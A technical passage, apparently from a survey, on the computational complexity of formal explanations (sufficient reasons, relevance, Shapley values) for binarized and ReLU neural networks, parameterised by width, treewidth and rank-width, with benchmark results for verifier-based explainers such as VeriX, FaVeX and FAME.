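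Zhang and colleagues could compile larger networks by considering only images that differ from a given one in a few pixels. With 100 features and at most four changed pixels, a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons took 109 seconds on average. Doubling that layer to 100 neurons raised the time to 653 seconds, while adding two layers of 30 neurons to the original network left it about the same, at 101 seconds. Depth did add time in another case, where adding a layer of 50 neurons to the network with 100 hidden neurons raised the time to 1,429 seconds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons per layer is probably the main factor. The resulting diagrams can verify reasons only against the few changes they include, which is a weaker guarantee than sufficiency over all completions.

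### Shapley values and relevance

Many practitioners explain decisions with scores instead of sufficient reasons. SHAP gives each feature an estimate of its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each player contributes to a team's result. To define it, let v(S) be the average output when we fix the features in S at their input values and choose the others at random. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in v when we fix i, with all features fixed one by one in a random order:

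φ_i = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum is over all sets S that do not contain i.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare these scores with relevance, using the function f that outputs x2 if x1 is 1 and x3 otherwise. With fair coin flips for the free features, the values are:

| Feature | Shapley value on 111 | Relevant on 111 | Shapley value on 101 | Relevant on 101 |
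|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | yes | −1/4 | yes |
| x2 | 3/8 | yes | −3/8 | yes |
| x3 | 1/8 | yes | 1/8 | no |

On the input 111, x1 is relevant because {x1, x2} is a minimal sufficient reason, but its Shapley value is 0. Fixing x1 second, after x2, raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, and fixing it second, after x3, lowers the average from 3/4 to 1/2. These effects cancel, and fixing x1 first or last doesn't change the average.

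The opposite happens on the input 101, where the output is 0 and the only minimal sufficient reason is {x1, x2}. This makes x3 irrelevant, but x3 still gets a positive score because, when x1 is not yet known, learning that x3 = 1 makes an output of 1 more likely.

The disagreement can also affect the ranking of features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for Boolean functions with any number of variables, irrelevant features can get higher scores than relevant ones. Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that Shapley values are inadequate for explaining decisions. That conclusion is too strong if the goal is to measure average influence, since x3 does change the average output when x1 is unknown. But the disagreement is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to know whether gender can appear in a minimal sufficient reason, because the auditor cannot tell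 from whether gender's score is zero.

Changing the definition is unlikely to give scores that are both accurate about relevance and easy to compute. If a score were 0 exactly when a feature is irrelevant, computing it would also decide whether the feature is relevant. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that deciding relevance is NP-complete for deterministic decomposable circuits, a class that includes SDDs, although computing ordinary Shapley values for these circuits takes polynomial time.

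The estimates also introduce errors. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software with exact Shapley values for decision trees trained on six datasets. SHAP ranked all the features correctly for only 113 of 3,200 inputs.

### Exact Shapley values by depth and width

The Shapley values for an input add up to the network's output on that input minus its average output. On 111, f outputs 1 and its Shapley values add up to 1/2, so its average output is 1/2, which means f outputs 1 on four of its eight inputs. Computing exact Shapley values is therefore at least as hard as counting the inputs on which a network outputs 1.

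Marzouk and colleagues use this to show that exact Shapley values are #P-hard for binarized networks with one hidden layer. They encode a CNF formula with three literals per clause in the usual way, giving each clause one hidden neuron that is connected only to the clause's three features. The number of inputs with output +1 then equals the number of satisfying assignments of the formula.

With the width fixed, exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time at any depth. The definition involves exponentially many sets S, but we can process the features one at a time, as we did when checking a reason. We now store a total probability for each combination of first-layer sums and size of S. We track the size because the weight in the formula depends only on it. This multiplies the number of combinations by at most n + 1, so 100 features and three neurons give at most about 104 million.

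Marzouk and colleagues represent this calculation as a tensor train, a chain of arrays with one array per feature. They first replace all the later layers with a table of outputs for the first layer's sign patterns. Each array then updates the counts for its feature, and multiplying the arrays along the chain gives the result. A computer with enough processors can multiply neighbouring pairs of arrays at the same time, so it needs only about seven rounds for 100 features. Working in parallel reduces the time but not the total work, so the width still has to be small.

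*Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers via Knowledge Compilation* (Bertossi and León, 2023) takes an alternative approach, converting a binarized network into a deterministic decomposable circuit and computing exact Shapley values from the circuit. The network classifies housing blocks as high or low value and has one hidden layer of 13 neurons. Using the circuit was much faster than repeatedly querying the network, and the network needs to be compiled only once for all later explanations. But the network has only 13 yes/no features, so a complete table of its outputs would have 8,192 rows. The experiment does not show that the method works for inputs of realistic size.

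### Capping the counters

Limiting width alone gives an XP algorithm for Shapley values, because the counters can go up to n. Marzouk and colleagues obtain an FPT algorithm by also limiting R, the number of agreeing inputs that a neuron needs to output +1. Further agreeing inputs make no difference once a counter reaches R, so the counter can stop there. With R = 5 and three neurons, there are 6^3 = 216 combinations of counts, whether the network has 100 features or 100,000. Only the thresholds in the first layer matter for this argument, since the table replaces the later layers.

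The same cap makes the questions about sufficient reasons FPT. For checking, we run the dynamic program with capped counters. For the other two questions, the cap limits how many choices we need to try in each group. Keeping more than R features from a group affects the counters only by leaving fewer features free. Leaving more than 2R features free has no further effect, because at least R of them must share a value, and the number with the other value can already be anything from 0 to R. Each group therefore has at most 3R + 1 choices that behave differently, however many features it contains. For R = 5 and two neurons, there are at most 16^4 = 65,536 choices in total.

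| Parameter | Checking | Minimum size and relevance | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | hard with one hidden layer | hard with one hidden layer | #P-hard with one hidden layer |
| Width | FPT | XP | XP |
| Width and R | FPT | FPT | FPT |

Requiring a small R places a strict condition on a neuron's threshold, not on its number of connections, although Marzouk and colleagues call R a measure of sparsity. For example, a neuron with 100 inputs and no bias has R = 50. If R were 5, the neuron would output −1 on a random input with a probability of only about 3 × 10^−24, so it would be almost constant. Small thresholds make more sense for neurons that each take only a few features as input.

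The parameter R comes from *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), which presents a solver that handles these counting conditions directly. Marzouk and colleagues report that limiting R during training also makes such networks faster to verify. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) lists increased sparsity as one way researchers have sped up verification. Both restrictions must be applied during training, because adjusting the thresholds of a finished network would change its decisions.

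## Networks with a simple connection graph

A wide network can still have a simple connection graph, for example if each neuron takes input from only a few neighbouring features. Treewidth and rank-width measure this simplicity. For binarized networks of any fixed treewidth, checking a sufficient reason takes polynomial time, however wide or deep the network is. Finding a minimum reason can still be NP-hard. For ReLU networks with large weights, even checking is coNP-complete at treewidth 2.

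### Treewidth

The connection graph has a node for each feature and neuron and an edge for each connection. A tree decomposition arranges overlapping groups of nodes, or bags, in a tree that meets two conditions:

- The two ends of every edge appear together in at least one bag.
- The bags that contain any given node form a connected part of the tree.

The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus 1. The treewidth of the graph is the smallest width among its decompositions.

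In the earlier two-neuron network for f, x1 and x2 feed one hidden neuron, h1, and x1 and x3 feed the other, h2. Since x1 feeds both hidden neurons and both feed the output neuron, these four nodes form a cycle, and a graph with a cycle has treewidth at least 2. The tree decomposition with bags {x1, h1, h2}, {h1, h2, output}, {x2, h1} and {x3, h2} has width 2, so the treewidth is exactly 2.

In a fully connected network with 784 inputs, 15 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, each input and output is connected to all 15 hidden neurons and nothing else. A tree decomposition can therefore use 794 bags, each containing the 15 hidden neurons and one other node, which gives width 15. No decomposition has a smaller width. If we merge 14 of the hidden neurons with a different input each, the 14 merged nodes, the last hidden neuron and one more input are all adjacent to each other. Some bag must contain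 all 16, so the merged graph has treewidth at least 15. Merging adjacent nodes never raises the treewidth, so the original graph's treewidth is exactly 15, and adding more inputs would not change it.

A wide layer between two narrow ones has little effect on treewidth. In a network with layers of 784, 15, 500 and 10 units, we can give each of the 500 neurons its own bag, along with all the units from the layers of 15 and 10. The treewidth is 25, although the width is 500.

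### Checking a reason bag by bag

Ordyniak and colleagues define a majority gate as one that outputs 1 when at least t of its inputs are 1, where each gate can have its own threshold t. A binarized neuron is such a gate because it only compares a count with a threshold. To convert a binarized network into a Boolean circuit, we replace each neuron with a majority gate and put a NOT gate on every connection with weight −1. Each NOT gate only splits an edge in two, so the treewidth does not change.

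To check a reason, the algorithm looks for a completion that changes the output. It works through the bags from the leaves of the tree to the root. A state records a value for every gate in the current bag and how many 1s each majority gate has received so far. The algorithm guesses a gate's value when the gate first appears and counts each wire once. When a gate appears for the last time, the algorithm discards the states in which the gate's count contradicts its guessed value. Where two branches of the tree meet, the algorithm pairs up states with the same gate values and adds their counts.

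For example, suppose a network has five features and three hidden neurons. Neuron i is on when at least two of "xi", "not xi+1" and "xi+2" are true, and the output is 1 when at least two neurons are on. On the all-ones input, all three neurons are on. The bags follow the order of the features, so we only need to remember the last two features and the number of neurons that are on. In the table, "10: 1" means that the last two features are 1 and 0 and one neuron is on.

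| After | x1 and x3 fixed | x1, x3 and x5 fixed |
|---|---|---|
| x2 | 10: 0, 11: 0 | 10: 0, 11: 0 |
| x3 | 01: 1, 11: 1 | 01: 1, 11: 1 |
| x4 | 10: 1, 11: 1, 11: 2 | 10: 1, 11: 1, 11: 2 |
| x5 | 00: 2, 01: 2, 10: 1, 10: 2, 11: 2, 11: 3 | 01: 2, 11: 2, 11: 3 |

With only x1 and x3 fixed, the completion 10110 leads to the final state "10: 1", which gives output 0, so {x1, x3} is not sufficient. Fixing x5 as well removes that state, and {x1, x3, x5} is sufficient.

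The same pattern with 1,000 features has 998 hidden neurons. Listing combinations of first-layer sums would be infeasible at that width, but the treewidth is at most 4, because each bag needs only three features, one hidden neuron and the output neuron. The check keeps at most about 4,000 states after each feature, so it takes around 8 million steps in total.

A circuit with treewidth k whose gates have at most m inputs needs at most (2(m + 1))^(k+1) states per bag, so checking is in XP with treewidth as the parameter. Capping the counters at the largest threshold R makes checking FPT in k and R together. In a fully connected network with one hidden layer, the bags hold the whole hidden layer, so this method is the same as the first-layer dynamic program.

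Circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates need no counters, because for an OR gate it is enough to remember whether one of its inputs has been 1. *Connecting Width and Structure in Knowledge Compilation (Extended Version)* (Amarilli, Monet and Senellart, 2017) shows how to compile such a circuit into a d-SDNNF, a more general relative of the SDD, in time linear in the size of the circuit and singly exponential in its treewidth. We can then check any number of reasons by counting completions, which takes linear time in the size of the compiled circuit. The paper also proves that, for the DNF and CNF formulas it studies, the compiled circuit must be exponentially large in the treewidth. *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (2018) extends the comparison to 12 kinds of circuit and decision diagram.

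### Rank-width

Treewidth is large for any graph with many edges, even a very regular one, but rank-width is small for some of these graphs. Any split of the nodes into two sets gives a matrix with a row for each node in one set, a column for each node in the other, a 1 where the two nodes are adjacent, and a 0 elsewhere. The cut-rank of the split is the rank of this matrix in arithmetic modulo 2. A rank decomposition is a tree whose leaves are the nodes of the graph and whose internal nodes each have three neighbours. Removing any edge of this tree splits the leaves into two sets. The width of the decomposition is the largest cut-rank of these splits, and the rank-width of the graph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. *Fast FPT algorithms for vertex subset and vertex partitioning problems* (2009) notes that for any fixed k, an algorithm can find a decomposition of width k,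 or determine that none exists, in time cubic in the number of nodes.

Two fully connected layers of 1,000 units have treewidth 1,000 but rank-width 1. If we add units to one side of the split one at a time, finishing the first layer before starting the second, the nonzero rows of the matrix of connections between the two sides are identical at every step, so its rank never exceeds 1. By the same argument, a fully connected network has rank-width at most 2, whatever its width and depth.

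This makes rank-width useless as a parameter if the graph ignores the weights. Adding a connection with weight 0 between two units in neighbouring layers does not change what a network computes, so every network is equivalent to a fully connected one with rank-width at most 2. An algorithm that was fast for small rank-width would therefore be fast for all networks.

The graph therefore has to record the weights. According to the survey *Rank-width* (2016), Kanté and Rao extended the measure to directed graphs and graphs with coloured edges, so each weight can have its own colour. In a binarized network, it is enough to record the signs. We can give each feature a single NOT gate and connect every neuron either to the feature or to its NOT gate. Features with the same list of signs then have identical rows. A matrix of rank r modulo 2 has at most 2^r different rows, so if the cut-rank is small,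 the features fall into a few groups, and those within a group are interchangeable. If the signs are random, the rank is usually close to the number of neurons in the narrower layer, and rank-width has little advantage over treewidth.

### A theorem for circuits of small rank-width

Ordyniak and colleagues state a general theorem for Boolean circuits with at most c majority gates, where c is a constant. It says that four problems are FPT with rank-width as the parameter:

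- finding a minimum sufficient reason for one decision
- finding the fewest changes that flip one decision
- finding the fewest feature values that guarantee a given class
- finding the fewest feature values that rule out a given class

The proof expresses each problem in monadic second-order logic, whose formulas can refer to nodes, edges and sets of nodes. Let A be the set of gates that output 1. A short formula can express that A is consistent, meaning that an AND gate is in A exactly when all its inputs are, and similarly for the other gates. A set S is a sufficient reason if every consistent A that agrees with the input on S has the original output. For circuits without majority gates, the theorem then follows from a result of Courcelle, Makowsky and Rotics. According to *Confronting Intractability via Parameters* (2011), testing a formula of this logic on a graph is FPT in the graph's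 rank-width and the formula's length.

No formula of fixed length in this logic can express "at least t inputs are 1" for every t. To handle majority gates, Ordyniak and colleagues therefore use an extended logic that can measure the size of a set, from *A logic-based algorithmic meta-theorem for mim-width* (Bergougnoux, Dreier and Jaffke, 2022). Each majority gate adds one measurement to the formula, and each measurement multiplies the running time by a power of the gate's threshold. The algorithm is FPT if the number of majority gates is constant, but otherwise the exponent grows with the number of gates. A binarized network has one majority gate per neuron, so the theorem covers only binarized networks with a constant number of neurons.

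The proof also has a gap. The logic of Bergougnoux and colleagues allows "there is a set" but not "for every set". That is enough to find a completion that refutes a proposed reason, or the fewest changes that flip a decision. But the formula for a minimum reason needs "for every set", because it requires that every consistent A keeps the output. The two problems about a whole class need it too.

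For minimum reasons, the theorem as stated cannot be correct unless P = NP. To see why, we can encode vertex cover in a circuit with two majority gates. Take a graph with nodes a, b and c and edges ab and bc, and make each node and each edge a feature with a weight:

| Feature | a | b | c | ab | bc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 201 | 202 | 204 | 297 | 294 |

The circuit outputs 0 if the weights of the features that are 1 add up to exactly 700, and 1 otherwise. The input is all zeros, so the output is 1. Only the weights of {a, b, ab} and {b, c, bc} add up to 700, so a set is a sufficient reason exactly when it contains at least one feature from each. The minimum sufficient reason is {b}, which is also the smallest vertex cover.

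For a general graph, we give node v the weight 2M + s_v, give edge uv the weight 3M − s_u − s_v, and set the target to 7M. If M is large enough, only two nodes and one edge can add up to the target. We choose the numbers s_v so that no two pairs have the same sum, so the edge must join the two nodes. Every sufficient reason must then contain, for each edge, either the edge itself or one of its ends. Replacing an edge with one of its ends never makes the reason longer, so the smallest sufficient reason has the same size as the smallest vertex cover.

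The circuit contains as many copies of each feature as its weight. One majority gate tests whether at least 7M copies are 1, and the other tests whether at least 7M + 1 are. The output is 1 if the first gate is off or the second is on. Removing the two majority gates leaves a graph with no cycles, so the circuit's full graph has treewidth at most 3 and bounded rank-width. The numbers s_v can be polynomial in the size of the vertex cover graph, so the circuit can have polynomial size too. An FPT algorithm for minimum reasons would therefore solve vertex cover in polynomial time.

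The same weights also work in the two-neuron ReLU network that tests whether a sum equals a target. With small integer weights, a table of achievable totals makes checking easy for that network, but the minimum-size problem is still NP-complete.

The difficulty disappears when the thresholds are small. A formula can express "at least three inputs are 1" by naming three different inputs, so its length depends only on the largest threshold R, and it needs no size measurements. The minimum-size problem is then FPT in rank-width and R, for any number of majority gates. The relevance problem is too, since the logic can also express that S is sufficient and stops being sufficient without t.

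| Circuit | Parameter | Checking | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR and NOT gates only | rank-width | FPT | FPT |
| Constant number of majority gates | rank-width | FPT | NP-hard with two majority gates |
| Any number of majority gates | treewidth | XP | NP-hard at treewidth 3 |
| Majority gates with thresholds up to R | rank-width and R | FPT | FPT |

Ordyniak and colleagues mainly apply the theorem to majority votes of decision trees, and that application is still valid. They give each tree one AND gate for every leaf with the rarer label. Without these AND gates, the circuit's graph has no cycles, so its treewidth is small when there are few such leaves. A single majority gate combines the trees, and its threshold is at most the number of trees. All four problems are therefore FPT in the number of trees and the number of rarer leaves per tree. Their 2024 version also covers OBDDs.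 *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models*, by Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider, gives fixed-parameter algorithms for computing probabilistic reasons, again for decision trees, lists and sets rather than neural networks.

### Large weights and real values

Treewidth limits how many units connect one part of a network to another, but not how much information each unit passes on. A binarized neuron passes on one bit, while a ReLU neuron can pass on a number with thousands of digits.

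If the connection graph of a ReLU network is a tree, large weights do not make explanations harder to check. Each feature and neuron feeds only one neuron, because a second route to the output would create a cycle. The inputs of a neuron therefore depend on separate features, so each can reach its lowest or highest value regardless of the others. This lets us compute the exact lowest and highest values of each neuron from those of its inputs, layer by layer up to the output.

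We can also find a minimum reason for such a network in polynomial time. For each neuron and each number k, we compute the best guarantee we can get by fixing k features below it, and then combine these results towards the output. Relevance is still NP-complete, because it is already NP-complete for perceptrons, whose graphs are trees.

Checking a reason becomes hard at treewidth 2. The two-neuron subset-sum network has treewidth 2, because every feature feeds the same two neurons, and checking a reason for its decision is coNP-complete when the weights are large. Unless P = NP, there is therefore no XP algorithm, with treewidth as the parameter, for checking reasons in ReLU networks with yes/no features and arbitrary weights. Pichler, Rümmele and colleagues (2012), in *Tractable Answer-Set Programming with Weight Constraints*, found a similar obstacle in logic programming. Bounded treewidth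 makes many reasoning problems tractable, but problems with weight constraints need further restrictions.

Treewidth can also be measured on a formula instead of a network. Chubarian, Joyce and Turán (2025), in *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width*, write a classifier as a polynomial that is at least 0 when the output is 1, and connect two features if they occur in the same term. For example, x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − x1x2 − x3x4 − 2 represents "(x1 or x2) and (x3 or x4)" and has treewidth 1. A perceptron has no products of features, so its treewidth is 0, yet some perceptrons need an OBDD of exponential size. Chubarian and colleagues therefore compile Bayesian network classifiers of bounded treewidth into OBDDs that are only approximately correct. These OBDDs cannot certify a sufficient reason for the original classifier, because a single wrong completion breaks the guarantee.

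*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that, with real-valued features, verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with four inputs and four neurons per layer. Verification here means deciding whether some input in one convex set leads to an output in another. The network simulates a computing machine by repeating the same block of layers, so a longer computation needs more depth but no more width. Putting two neighbouring layers in each bag of a tree decomposition shows that the treewidth is at most 7. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) compares such a network to a program, with width corresponding to the number of real-valued registers in use, and concludes that limiting width alone cannot make verification tractable.

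### Pruning and local connections

Pruning removes connections from a network, usually those with the smallest weights. A graph with N nodes and treewidth k has at most kN edges, so a low treewidth requires heavy pruning. A fully connected network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 894 nodes, 79,400 connections and treewidth 100. To reach treewidth 10, we would have to remove at least 88% of the connections.

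Removing that many connections may still not be enough, because the treewidth depends on which ones remain. If there are as many neurons as features and each neuron keeps three features at random, the treewidth typically grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Sparsity alone does not make verification easy either, since verification stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and small, sparse weights.

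Local connections reduce treewidth more. Suppose each neuron in a convolutional layer reads a 3 × 3 patch of a 28 × 28 image, and all 676 neurons feed one output. If we go through the image row by row, each bag needs at most 59 pixels, one hidden neuron and the output neuron, so the treewidth is at most 60. A fully connected layer of the same size would have treewidth 676. But 59 binary pixels can still take about 6 × 10^17 combinations of values, and no other order can bring the treewidth below 26, because merging each neuron with the top-left pixel of its patch leaves a graph that contains a 26 × 26 grid, which has treewidth 26.

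Pruning whole neurons affects treewidth more predictably than pruning connections. In the network with 100 hidden neurons, each one we remove lowers the treewidth by 1, so keeping 15 leaves a treewidth of 15. Accuracy may fall as the layer shrinks. Training might also produce structure without such limits, but *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* considers it unclear which assumptions about that structure would be natural, and whether networks trained on real data satisfy them.

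## Running exact explainers on trained networks

Current software takes under a minute to find a provably sufficient reason for a decision by an image classifier with 100 ReLU neurons. For classifiers with hundreds of thousands of neurons, it takes more than an hour per image and usually cannot prove the reason is minimal. In both cases, the guarantee covers only limited changes to each pixel. The way the software works suggests that run time depends mainly on how many neurons could be either on or off under those changes, but no published experiment covered here separates the effect of this number from the effects of depth and width.

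### The deletion algorithm with a verifier

The standard explainer is the deletion procedure described earlier, with a program called a verifier doing the checks. Given a network and a set of allowed inputs, the verifier either proves that the decision is the same for all of them or returns a counterexample, an allowed input with a different decision. The explainer keeps a feature if freeing it produces a counterexample.

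The table shows two runs on the input 111 for f, which outputs x2 if x1 is 1 and x3 otherwise.

| Order | Feature to free | Verifier's result | Keep the feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | x1 | proof that the output stays at 1 | no |
| | x2 | counterexample 101 | yes |
| | x3 | counterexample 010 | yes |
| x3, x2, x1 | x3 | proof that the output stays at 1 | no |
| | x2 | counterexample 101 | yes |
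| | x1 | counterexample 010 | yes |

The first order gives {x2, x3} and the second gives {x1, x2}. Each run makes one call per feature and ends with a minimal reason, though not always one with the fewest possible features.

In practice, a verifier may reach its time limit without an answer, in which case the explainer keeps the feature. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) proves that the result is still a sufficient reason as long as the verifier's proofs are correct. The result is certain to be minimal only if the verifier always reaches an answer.

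### Early results on small networks

In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) ran the deletion algorithm on networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 ReLU neurons. They translated each network into a mixed-integer linear program, with a yes/no variable for each neuron to represent whether it is on or off. On 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features, finding a minimal reason took less than a second on average.

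Explaining decisions about images took much longer. For networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons that tell apart two handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, finding a minimal reason took about 53 seconds and the reason contained 64% of the 784 pixels on average. When the algorithm went through the pixels from top left to bottom right, it removed pixels at the top of the image from the reason and kept those at the bottom.

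Ignatiev and colleagues also searched for minimum reasons, using the hitting sets described earlier. Their algorithm picks a smallest set that hits every flipping set found so far and runs the verifier on it. If the verifier returns a counterexample, the features that changed form a new set to hit. For f on 111, one possible run is:

| Set to check | Counterexample | New set to hit |
|---|---|---|
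| empty set | 000 | {x1, x2, x3} |
| {x1} | 101 | {x2} |
| {x2} | 010 | {x1, x3} |
| {x1, x2} | none | – |

This search for a minimum reason may need exponentially many calls. With 30 minutes per dataset, it explained every record in only nine of the 12 datasets. On a hepatitis dataset, it shortened the average reason from 11.4 features to 9.4 but raised the average time from 0.06 to 2.9 seconds. It found no minimum reason for any MNIST image within an hour.

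These explanations let free pixels take any value. Wu and colleagues instead let each free pixel change by at most ε, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They also checked pixels in a better order, starting with those whose individual changes affect the network's confidence least. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 300 seconds per check, the average reason had 181 pixels and took 175 seconds, compared with 294 pixels when the order was random. For a convolutional network that recognises German traffic signs (the GTSRB dataset), with ε = 0.005, the average reason had 357 pixels and took 854 seconds.

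### What a small range gives up

A sufficient reason computed for a given ε guarantees the decision only for changes up to ε. Wu and colleagues show this with an image of a 0. At ε = 0.01, all the pixels can vary at once without changing the decision, so the empty set is a sufficient reason. This proves that the decision is stable under tiny changes, but it doesn't identify which parts of the image make it a 0. As ε grows, more pixels must be fixed to guarantee the decision.

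Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, varied ε on one MNIST network:

| ε | Average size of the reason | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 59 pixels | 53 seconds |
| 0.009 | 119 pixels | 82 seconds |
| 0.012 | 219 pixels | 110 seconds |

A reason that is sufficient for one ε is also sufficient for any smaller ε, but may not be for a larger one. A short reason may therefore reflect a small ε rather than a simple decision.

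The restriction is least useful for yes/no features. If gender is coded as 0 or 1, any ε below 1 prevents the verifier from testing a change of gender. It would test only meaningless values such as 0.95, so an auditor who finds gender irrelevant at ε = 0.05 learns nothing about whether the model discriminates by gender.

For images, however, the full range includes inputs in which the free pixels are random noise, and a user may not care what the network does with those. Limiting the changes excludes these inputs, but it also excludes realistic changes such as a missing stroke in a digit.

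### Undecided neurons

A small range also makes checking easier. In the two-neuron network with weights 3, 5, 6 and 7 and target 11, the hidden neurons compute max(0, s − 11) and max(0, 11 − s), where s is the weighted sum. On the all-ones input, s is 21. If every feature can take any value from 0 to 1, s can fall anywhere between 0 and 21, so either neuron could be on or off. At ε = 0.1, each feature stays between 0.9 and 1, so s stays between 18.9 and 21. The first neuron is then always on and the second always off, so the network is linear over the whole range and one calculation is enough to check it.

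A neuron is undecided if it is on for some allowed inputs and off for others. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe how the best current verifiers handle such neurons, using a method called branch and bound:

1. The verifier computes bounds on the output. For each undecided neuron it replaces the bent ReLU function with straight lines above and below it.
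2. If the bounds prove that the decision cannot change, the check is done. The verifier also searches for a counterexample, which would end the check too.
3. Otherwise it picks an undecided neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off, and repeats the process for each.

For example, if a neuron's sum z can lie between −1 and 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2. At z = 0, this line allows an output of 1/2, although the true output is 0. Such errors add up across neurons and layers, and splitting removes them. Splitting u undecided neurons may produce 2^u cases, as in the earlier method of listing on/off patterns, but with good bounds a check often needs few splits or none.

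When Wu and colleagues ran the MNIST network with 20 neurons without any splitting, the average time fell from 175 seconds to 106. But the average reason grew from 181 pixels to 331, because the bounds alone could not prove that the extra pixels were free.

### Explaining through a smaller network

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation needed for each check by running it on a smaller, abstract network. They merge neurons that behave similarly over the allowed inputs, and replace their contribution to the next layer with an interval that contains every value it could take. The abstract network therefore outputs a range that always includes the original network's output. If a set of features guarantees the decision for the whole range, that set is also sufficient for the original network.

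Both outcomes occur on the two-neuron network for f, which outputs 1 when max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + max(0, x3 − x1) is at least 1. Suppose the abstract network keeps the first neuron and replaces the second with an interval.

- With x1 = x2 = 1 fixed, the first neuron outputs 1. The interval cannot go below 0, so the sum is at least 1 and {x1, x2} is sufficient.
- With x2 = x3 = 1 fixed, the interval runs from 0 to 1. At x1 = 0 the first neuron outputs 0, so the lowest possible sum is 0 and the check fails. The suspected counterexample is 011, but the original network outputs 1 on it. The algorithm therefore restores the second neuron and checks again, this time successfully.

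The full algorithm starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% whenever a check fails for this reason. The table gives average times for 100 images from each of three datasets, including CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs.

| Dataset and inputs | Hidden layers | ε | Original network | With abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 784 pixels | 7 layers of 200 sigmoid neurons | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s |
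| CIFAR-10, 1,024 colour pixels | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected, all ReLU | 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| GTSRB, 1,024 colour pixels | 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected, all sigmoid | 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

A sigmoid neuron's output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Over a small range of inputs, many such neurons stay close to 0 or close to 1, which makes them easy to merge. Two of the three results are therefore for networks outside the ReLU class.

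All the reasons found by Bassan and colleagues' algorithm were sufficient. Anchors, a popular sampling method, took about a second or less per image, but at most 25% of its explanations on any dataset were sufficient. Bassan and colleagues also prove that their algorithm finds a minimal reason, but the proof assumes that the verifier can settle every check on the original network. Their verifier computes only approximate bounds on the outputs, so the reason can include pixels that don't matter.

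### FaVeX and FAME

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, the usual baseline for newer explainers. VeriX+ tries to free a batch of features with one call and halves the batch if the call fails. FaVeX, by De Palma and colleagues, starts the same way but switches to single features once a batch of one fails. It also reuses the case splits from earlier checks. It starts each counterexample search from the most promising input of the previous search and changes only the newly freed feature.

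The table shows average times for MNIST images. All three methods use the same verifier.

| Hidden layers | ReLU neurons | ε | One feature at a time | Batches only | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| 2 layers of 50 | 100 | 0.2 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| 2, mostly convolutional | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 1,165 s | 1,027 s | 613 s |
| 6, mostly convolutional | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 7,980 s | 9,165 s | 4,447 s |

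On the largest network, testing features in batches is slower than testing them one at a time. The reasons for this network's decisions contain more than half of the pixels, so most batches fail and the algorithm has to split them again.

The last two rows also use a weaker kind of explanation. With the ordinary deletion algorithm and a limit of 60 seconds per check, the verifier found no counterexamples on the two convolutional networks, so every pixel in the reason was there because the verifier had failed to reach an answer. De Palma and colleagues therefore leave unresolved pixels free during later checks, while still listing them in the reason, so that the search for counterexamples can change more pixels. On the largest network, the time fell from about four hours to 74 minutes, and the verifier found counterexamples for 207 of the 457 pixels in the average reason.

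Unlike ordinary counterexamples, those counterexamples may also change the unresolved pixels, so they don't show that a pixel is needed when the rest of the reason is fixed. In a nine-feature example from the same paper, the ordinary algorithm proves that the eighth feature is free, while the new algorithm includes it in the reason. The reason is still sufficient, but it may not be minimal.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once without splitting cases. For each competing class, it computes a linear upper bound on how far that class's score can exceed the predicted class's score. Each freed pixel adds a fixed amount to the bound, and any group of pixels can be freed safely if its total stays within the slack. With two classes, this is the perceptron problem, and the greedy algorithm solves it. With ten classes, the group must stay within nine slacks,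 and freeing as many pixels as possible is NP-hard, as it was for two perceptrons, so FAME uses a greedy approximation.

Bounds computed with every pixel allowed to change at once are often too loose to show that any pixel can be removed from the explanation. FAME first assumes that only a few pixels can change, removes the pixels it can, and recomputes the bounds. An exact run of VeriX+ can then remove any unnecessary pixels that remain. The table gives the average explanation size and time at ε = 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB.

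| Network | VeriX+ | FAME, bounds only | FAME followed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

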